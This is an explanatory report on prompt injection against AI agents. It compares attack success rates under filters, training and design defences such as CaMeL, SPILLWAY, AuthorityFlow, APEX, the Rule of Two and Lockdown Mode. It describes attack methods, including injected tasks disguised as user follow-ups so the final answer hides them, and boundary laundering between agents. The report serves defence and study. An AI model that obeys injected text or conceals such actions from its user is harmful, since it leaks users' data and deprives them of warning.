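| Llama-3.1-8B | Separate input channel for the page | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SecAlign, a trained defence | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agent split so that the part reading the page never holds the token | 0% |
| GPT-4o | General rule against disclosing the token | 31.9% |
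| GPT-4o | Rule that also lists forbidden actions, such as signing or encoding | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | The same list, with a ban on sending the token "in any form" | 0% |

The first three rows show that neither training nor a separate channel solved the problem. They don't show that either made it worse, because identical runs could differ by about 13 percentage points. SecAlign blocked a standard override instruction, the attack it was built for, in all 20 trials. The prompted rule was easy to add and effective with its catch-all phrase, but without those three words, the agent would have leaked about half the time.

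A classifier did best among the protections that rely on recognising an attack. GPT-4o-mini, asked only whether a page contained instructions to disclose or encode a secret, flagged all 80 disguised attacks and no clean pages. Its task was easier than the agent's because it didn't have to summarise the page and its prompt described what to look for. A general classifier wouldn't have that description, and Rahman and Kim didn't test this one against attackers who adapted to it.

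They also tried disguised attacks on the ChatGPT product, and the attacks failed in all 48 valid trials. OpenAI may have added a filter or used a different system prompt or model, but outsiders can't tell which. Results from a bare model therefore don't necessarily apply to a product built on it, which may be more or less vulnerable.

### Attacks that the final answer leaves out

An attack success rate counts all successes alike, but Mara could limit the damage if her assistant's answer mentioned that it had shared a document with a stranger. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how often the final answer doesn't reveal the attacker's task. They ran all 949 AgentDojo pairs on four models and had GPT-4o judge each answer.

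Lee and colleagues noticed that agents tend to report whatever they did last, so an agent that returns to the user's request after an injected task usually gives an answer about that request. They therefore wrote an attack that presents the injected task as a follow-up from the user and then directs the agent back to its original work.

On Llama-3.3-70B, this attack succeeded 32.5% of the time, almost the same as an older attack at 32.1%. But the new attack succeeded without a trace in the answer in 23.8% of cases, and the older one in only 2.6%. Protections changed the results on Qwen3-235B as follows:

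| Protection | Attack succeeded | Succeeded with no sign in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Delimiters around tool results | 56.3% | 36.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 41.3% | 33.5% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 12.4% | 7.6% |
| Task Shield, which checks each tool call against the user's task | 11.2% | 10.8% |

Delimiters again had no effect. The classifier and Task Shield each blocked about four fifths of the attacks, but Mara would have had little warning of the rest. Nearly all the attacks that got past Task Shield left no sign in the answer, so a company can't rely on users to notice what its filters miss.

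"No sign" here refers only to the answer. The document system would still have a record of the new sharing link.

### One attempt and two hundred attempts

Anthropic publishes attack success rates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reports figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

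According to Digital Applied (2026), the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. In the same card, Anthropic describes the underlying model as broadly as resistant to attack as its recent predecessors, although it had the best result so far on a prompt injection test run by an outside company, Gray Swan. Anthropic also reports that its cheaper Sonnet 5 resists attacks better than Sonnet 4.6.

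These figures mean little without the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 18% |

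The risk implied by a published rate also depends on what the rate counts. If 0.41% were the share of individual attempts that worked, and those attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, that chance would be 0.41%. A buyer comparing two models needs to know which of these rates each card reports.

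Real attempts are rarely independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 85% after ten attempts, but the measured rate was still below 80% after 200. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost always failed in others. Sending the same email a hundred times to the same assistant may achieve little more than sending it once.

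Changing the wording helps the attacker more. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of their signature attack, whose success rates on GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100%. An attacker who tried one at random would succeed 52% of the time, and trying two or three would raise the chance to 82% or 96%. Inventing a new disguise was much harder. Thirteen new ones failed in all 130 trials. An attacker who finds one working template can therefore reuse it with little effort, and so can anyone who obtains a copy.

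### What filters can still do

Most people who plant hostile text don't run an 800-step search. Khodayari and colleagues found that most injections on public web pages reuse a small set of templates. A classifier trained on known attacks should catch many of them. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Protect AI's classifier cut the success of their new attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48% to 7%, although the attack was more sophisticated than most of what the web scans found. The same company's classifier let through 90% of attacks in Nasr and colleagues' search. Both results are useful because a company will receive many more copied attacks than custom ones.

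Even simple measures can help a weak model against fixed attacks. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) used 240 attacks, half of them deliberately obvious, to test three small models that managed computer networks. The models chose an unsafe action 82.5% of the time without protection and 18.3% with spotlighting. When a second model call reviewed the proposed action without seeing the hostile text, the rate fell to 10%. Spotlighting worked far better here than on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen3-235B, so a company should test it on the model it uses.

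Filters also make custom attacks harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search took a median of 13 attempts without protection and 46 with PIGuard, counting only the scenarios where it succeeded. In one challenge of the human competition, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against the same model with extended reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. But with PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same competition, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, perhaps because different people took part or had practised more by then.

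PIGuard's effect on ordinary work is less clear. It nearly halved task completion in Nasr and colleagues' tests, but He and colleagues found no drop on clean tasks with Qwen3-4B and a small one with Llama-3.1-8B. The two teams used different agents and may have set the filter up differently. When an attack was present, PIGuard reduced the share of tasks Qwen3-4B finished from 44% to 34% because it discarded the whole message containing the injection. In Mara's case, it would remove the supplier's delivery date along with the hostile instruction.

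A company can recover some of that loss by having the filter hold messages for review instead of deleting them, provided false alarms are rare enough for someone to check what it holds. Reviewing alerts can also limit an attacker's attempts. If Mara's security team blocks a sender after five failed attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives the attacker about a 5% chance overall, instead of 63%. Blocking the sender won't help if the attacker has already practised on another copy of the assistant and sends Mara only the version that worked.

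## Designs that limit what a misled model can do

Filters and training are meant to stop attackers from misleading a model, but they sometimes fail. Other designs use ordinary code to restrict what a misled model can do. In Rahman and Kim's tests, for example, leaks fell to zero once the part of the agent that read the web page no longer held the secret. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) covers a set of such designs by eleven authors from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. These designs deliberately prevent agents from taking on arbitrary tasks, which makes the agents somewhat less useful but more secure.

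### CaMeL plans before it reads

The best-known design of this kind began with *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues found a flaw in this division and built CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, to fix it. Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

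Suppose Mara makes this request, and a guest who can edit the notes has replaced Bob's address with their own. The privileged model sees only Mara's request and turns it into a program, which might look like this in simplified form:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name     = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
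document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The plan is complete before either model reads the notes. If the guest had also added an instruction to forward the payroll file, only the quarantined model would process it, and that model can't forward anything. It can only supply the values the program requests.

However, a false value is enough for the attack to work here. The program follows Mara's request exactly, but `address` now contains the guest's address, so Willison's original design would send the guest the document.

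CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches tags to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds of tag, one for the sources a value came from and one for who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags. In Mara's case, the tags might be:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that guests can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
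| `address` | The same file | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | The company's drive | Mara's department, including Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call and the tags on its arguments, then allows or refuses it. Suppose the policy for email requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment. The guest isn't one, so the interpreter stops the email or asks Mara to approve it. If the email had been addressed to Bob's real address, the interpreter would have allowed it without asking her. The policy doesn't have to detect an attack, so rewording the notes would not help the guest.

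Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. It would also have helped with the three permitted calls that leaked Mara's negotiating limit. The new document would have inherited the internal email's restrictions, even though the model had rewritten the figure, so the interpreter would have blocked sharing the document with an outsider. But the same rule would require Mara's approval before any summary that drew on an internal email, however harmless, could go to a supplier.

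### What CaMeL guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define the first part of the guarantee to mean that untrusted data can influence which planned branch a program takes but can't add a new one. Suppose a program places an order if a supplier has confirmed the price and otherwise asks again. A forged confirmation can trigger the order, but it can't make the program delete a file, because no branch does that.

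The second part depends on the policies, which determine what data each tool call may use and where that data may go. CaMeL only enforces these policies, so a policy that lets anyone receive any document offers no protection.

CaMeL also depends on the user's request and the tool descriptions being trustworthy, because the privileged model reads both. An instruction hidden in a tool description, as in Invariant Labs' demonstrations, could influence the plan. CaMeL would not have stopped Zenity's link to ChatGPT either, because the application presented the attacker's text as the employee's request.

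Information can also leak without appearing in any message. Suppose a program opens a public web page only if Mara's mailbox mentions redundancies. The request contains nothing from her mail, but the page's owner can infer from it that her mailbox mentions them. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), Debenedetti and colleagues analysed such leaks, as well as leaks through errors and timing. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks which data determined whether a step would run. This covers their examples of conditional requests and errors. Their timing example needs a clock, which the interpreter doesn't have.

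*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that imitate the markers between pieces of data, so the quarantined model extracts the wrong value. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 25.0% against CaMeL without policies and 23.1% with its normal tracking. CaMeL's strict mode stopped all of them, but only with precise policies, and complete policies are much harder to write for real workplaces than for a test.

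### How much work gets done

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Other teams have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo and agree that few attacks succeed, but their results for ordinary tasks differ widely.

In *APEX*, CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.0% to 1.1%, but it completed 76.3% of tasks with no attack present, compared with 88.7% for an unprotected agent. *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies enforced, and attack success fell from 28.3% to 0.4% while task completion fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

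The teams used different models and settings, and an automated test may have no user to approve a call that a policy has blocked. Each team was also presenting a rival design, so it had little reason to get the best results from CaMeL. Still, buyers are likely to see a noticeable loss of usefulness, and possibly a severe one.

Better models reduce that loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on a set of professional tasks that several agents share. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the team had to document the format of every tool's results.

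CaMeL also makes tasks more expensive. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with an unprotected agent.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL's approach suits a request like Mara's, where the steps are clear and only the details are missing. It is much harder to apply when the agent has to read something before it can plan the steps. For example, when a programmer asks an agent to find out why a test fails, neither the programmer nor a model that hasn't read the error can identify which files to change.

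One response is to plan for everything that might happen, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) did for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan had to cover so many possible screen states that the planning model produced about three times as much text as all the calls to the models that read the screen. Running 17 tasks cost $5.40, or $11.57 with an added check that two views of the page were consistent.

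Other defences also struggle with changing tasks. In *AgentDyn* (2026), an unprotected GPT-4o agent completed about half of such tasks under attack, and every defence added to it sharply reduced that share. On AgentDojo, more than half of the tasks had still succeeded with most of these defences. AgentDojo results may therefore make defences look more practical than they are.

Some requests deliberately let outside text decide what an agent does. *APEX* gives the example of asking an agent to carry out the to-do items in an email. The task requires following the email's instructions, so a rule against following outside instructions can't apply. The user would have to state whose items the agent may act on and what actions it may take, and approve anything beyond that.

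### Policies that someone has to maintain

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's permission system confusing, doubts that ordinary users can do this. A company could write the policies for its employees, but it would have to revise them whenever its tools changed. PromptArmor's study of connectors suggests that this happens often.

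Some rules are also hard to express as a check on a single call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires an agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL's policies run only when the program calls a tool, so they can't easily detect a missing action. CaMeL may also detect a problem late. If the agent needs approval before disconnecting a computer and the plan has no step to get it, CaMeL will run all the earlier steps before refusing to disconnect the computer.

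CaMeLoT, the team's extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before running it. It maps the paths the program could take and uses a model checker, a tool for proving statements about such maps, to test each rule on every path. If a rule fails, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the privileged model uses that path to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. CaMeL still has to check details known only during the task, such as an email's actual recipient.

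### Why several protected agents can be unsafe together

Companies increasingly divide work among agents, as ServiceNow does. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the group.

In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinator gets the records from a database agent and has a notification agent send the summary. An attacker has put an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treat the records as untrusted, so the attack doesn't change their plans. But the coordinator includes the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treats the whole request as coming from its user and plans an extra email to the attacker.

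The team calls this boundary laundering, because the text loses its untrusted status when it passes between agents. They also prove that if agents can pass results to each other in their requests, any group of two or more agents that includes a tool with untrusted output can have its plan changed this way, even if CaMeL protects every member.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The coordinator's request would contain only an instruction to send the supplied text to the supplied recipient, and the interpreter would reject any request that contained tool output. The data keeps its tags, so the receiving agent's policies still work. A similar design could have kept the text of the hostile ServiceNow ticket out of the second agent's instructions.

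On a version of AgentDojo split among several agents, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past separate protection was a case of boundary laundering. The tests used AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which GPT-5.5 resisted completely with no added protection, so the averages understate what a determined attacker could do to unprotected agents.

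### Meta's Rule of Two

Few developers will rebuild their product around CaMeL, but they can still decide which powers to combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

| Property | Closest part of Willison's lethal trifecta | What Meta adds |
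|---|---|---|
| A: it processes untrustworthy inputs | Exposure to untrusted content | Nothing significant |
| B: it can access sensitive systems or private data | Access to private data | Sensitive systems, even if they hold no secrets |
| C: it can change state or communicate externally | A way to send data out | Any action that changes something, such as deleting a file |

Meta's version therefore also covers an email whose injected instructions make an agent delete a database or make a payment. If an agent needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions.

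Meta illustrates the options with a hypothetical email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders (giving up A), work in a test environment with no real data (giving up B), or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (giving up C). An agent can also switch options during a session. It might research a subject on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

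Applying the rule requires knowing everything an agent can do. A developer who counted only the listed tools and credentials would have approved both Copilot and Cline's triage agent. Copilot seemed to lack property C because it couldn't send email, but in the EchoLeak attack it could write an image address that the browser would fetch. Cline's triage agent seemed to lack B because it had almost no secrets of its own, but it could fill a cache that the release job trusted.

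Meta offers the rule as guidance for developers and illustrates it with hypothetical examples. It recognises that some popular uses don't fit the rule, especially agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means giving a program only the access its job requires. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised. It advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and whether its task stays within permitted limits.

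A stolen credential is also less useful if it expires soon after the task. If the master key that LiteLLM's staff accidentally published had lasted only an hour, it would have been useless to the attacker months later. Cline has already stopped using permanent publishing tokens.

Companies can apply these methods with existing software, but the setup takes work, and an agent with too little access will sometimes fail at a legitimate task. Short credential lifetimes don't stop an injection that takes effect while the credential is valid. The EchoLeak email, for example, needed only the access Copilot had while answering one question. Narrowing permissions helps more, but not when the attacker wants something the job requires, as in the ServiceNow ticket attack.

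### Lists of permitted destinations

If an agent can contact only approved addresses, a planted instruction can't make it send data directly to an unknown server. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has such an allow-list. The settings screen shown in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lets a developer choose the permitted domains and types of web request. Allowing only requests that read pages would prevent the agent from posting a form, but Codex could still leak a secret by including it in a web address it requests.

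An allowlist blocks any site the company didn't think to include, so an agent that looks up documentation may fail when it needs an unfamiliar one. A longer list causes fewer interruptions but gives data more ways to leak. Data left Copilot, for example, through approved Microsoft services.

A fixed list is even less practical for email, because Mara has to write to new people all the time. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026), a research system, therefore works out the permitted targets during each task. It relies on tools returning data in labelled fields. An email's sender is in a field meant for an identity, while injected instructions are usually in free text such as the body. SPILLWAY allows a recipient that the user named or that came from an identity field. It refuses one that came from free text, with a few exceptions for recipients the user described indirectly.

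This check would refuse Mara's request to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes, even if nobody had tampered with the notes. A second model can therefore reconsider a refused call, checking whether the request implies that recipient and whether the user wanted that action and content. To stop an attacker from misleading this model too, SPILLWAY first removes text that looks like an instruction to the agent. The second model can't approve any target that was in the removed text. Without this restriction, it approved a payment to an attacker's account when the user asked to pay a bill.

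Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with three models on AgentDojo. None of the 2,847 standard attacks sent anything to the attacker's chosen target. Protected agents finished 52% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54% for unprotected ones, and SPILLWAY added less than half a second per task.

One text-removal rule matches the exact template AgentDojo uses for its attacks, which makes the test easier. But the recipient check also stopped every attack in a separate run with one of the models and no text-removal rules. When the team replayed injections written by PISmith, the automated attacker, 0.6% succeeded. Those injections were not adapted to SPILLWAY, and Nasr and colleagues showed how much adapting to a defence can raise attack success.

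SPILLWAY is less certain to help if the attacker is also the sender, as in Mara's case, because the attacker's address is then in an identity field. The team tried 126 attacks of this kind. Only one worked against the unprotected agent, and SPILLWAY blocked it, so the test is weak evidence of how well SPILLWAY would handle stronger attacks.

### The right tool with the wrong value

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies parameter poisoning, in which the agent makes the call the user wanted but with a value the attacker chose. The attacker therefore doesn't always need a new recipient or an extra step. For example, a user asks an agent to pay a known supplier. The bank's protected record has the correct account number, but the agent uses a different one from a note on an earlier transaction.

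The AuthorityFlow defence decides, for each task, which sources may determine which values. A customer's review is a reasonable source for whether a restaurant is good, but not for where to send its deposit. AuthorityFlow sets these rules from the user's request and the tools' specifications before it examines the values the agent proposes. It then traces each value to a source text and checks that the text supports the value and that the source is allowed to determine it.

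These are the results for 144 cases built on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-27B running the agent:

| Protection | Attack success | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Sandwiching | 72.2% | 91.7% | 20.8% |
| MELON | 79.2% | 86.8% | 2.8% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.7% | 43.8% | 29.2% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% | 27.1% |

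MELON gave little protection because it flags tool calls that don't depend on the user's request, and this call does. CaMeL gave by far the best protection but also blocked about half of the ordinary work. AuthorityFlow blocked much less of that work but allowed more attacks. Adding a step that tries to correct a rejected value raised task completion under attack to 58.3% without changing attack success.

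AuthorityFlow depends on a second model to interpret the request and judge the evidence. Replacing that model with Llama-3.3-70B raised attack success to 24.3%. Wang and colleagues say the model still needs to be more robust against complex attacks, so this design brings back part of the problem that CaMeL's interpreter avoids.

### APEX checks actions as they are about to happen

*APEX* tries to combine CaMeL's firm limits with the freedom to change plans. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and what may determine each argument, but doesn't fix the steps. If Mara asks her assistant to confirm the price to Northfield, APEX's contract might permit one email, with the recipient taken from Northfield's earlier message and the price from the signed contract. The assistant may search in any order.

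Before the assistant sends the email, APEX works back from the recipient and the price to check whether the contract and the records of earlier tool calls justify them. APEX also uses random decoy tokens to detect when an agent has used text it had no reason to use. If APEX blocks a call, it tries to repair the call with values it has already verified. If that fails, it either gives the rest of the task to a new agent that hasn't seen the hostile text or stops.

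On AgentDojo, APEX reduced attack success from 17.0% to zero. The agent completed 86.6% of ordinary tasks, two percentage points fewer than without protection. Across six sets of tests, which also covered MCP servers and skills, the highest attack success rate was 0.56%. No attack succeeded in three further tests with programs that revise their injections. The contract check was essential in one of the six sets, where removing it raised attack success from zero to 57.6%.

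These are the best results of any design discussed here, but they come from APEX's developers, and APEX is also research software. Its protection depends on the contract reflecting what the user meant. A vague request may produce a contract that blocks legitimate work, and if the model misreads the request, APEX will enforce the mistake. An attacker can't influence the contract directly, since the model writes it before seeing any outside text.

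### People who approve by habit

Most of these designs sometimes need a person to decide whether an action should go ahead. Approval is already common in products, including Cursor, ServiceNow and ChatGPT's workspace agents, and it can stop an action that no policy covers. But it slows the agent and reduces its autonomy, since an agent that keeps asking for approval can't work unattended overnight.

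Approval also becomes less effective when users are asked for it often. Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations, and Willison describes how people who must approve everything may start saying yes without thinking. Even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

A company can reduce fatigue by asking users to approve only unusual actions. CaMeL's policies can let an email to a known colleague go out automatically but require approval for one to the guest's address. The approval request could also include where the address came from, which would give Mara more information than a box asking only whether to send an email. The request has to show everything the call would send, which Cursor's box in the WhatsApp demonstration did not.

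Meta hopes other AI agents may eventually supervise such actions. This would avoid fatigue, but an attacker might be able to mislead the supervising model too.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for organisations whose staff face a high risk of attack, and began offering it to personal accounts in June. It removes features that could carry data out of ChatGPT instead of trying to judge each use. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, it has these effects:

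| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT may not retrieve or display them |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, though users can still upload files |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Off |

Cached pages are copies that OpenAI already holds. If an injected instruction makes ChatGPT open an address containing a secret, the request never leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server receives nothing. ShadowLeak could not have worked in this mode because it needed Deep Research and a live connection.

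In this mode, users give up current information and many of ChatGPT's agent features. OpenAI says most people don't need the mode, and a user with a personal account can turn it off for a single chat. This is convenient, but someone in a hurry may turn it off in a chat where they encounter an attack.

Lockdown Mode also leaves several ways for data to leak. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so an administrator has to choose which ones remain. OpenAI advises against letting even a trusted app make changes that an outsider might see. The mode doesn't affect Codex's network access or ChatGPT's memory, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it prevents every leak.

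### False information in an ordinary answer

Even an agent that can't send, change or delete anything can still mislead its user. Suppose an outsider's email falsely says that Northfield's next delivery will be three weeks late. Mara's assistant includes this in the briefing she asked for, and Mara takes the harmful action herself by buying the timber elsewhere.

OpenAI and Meta acknowledge that neither Lockdown Mode nor the Rule of Two prevents this. SPILLWAY's guarantee covers where data goes, not whether the content is true. *APEX* also excludes cases where the user has authorised a reply and the attacker influences only the reply's content. SPILLWAY removes claims that a payee's account has changed, but such a rule works only against lies that someone has anticipated.

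An assistant could at least show Mara where each statement came from. Copilot didn't mention the EchoLeak email as a source because the email contained an instruction not to. An interpreter like CaMeL's records the source of every value in ordinary code, so the application could display the sources without relying on the model. Mara would then see that the news of the delay came from someone outside Northfield, and could call the supplier before ordering elsewhere.
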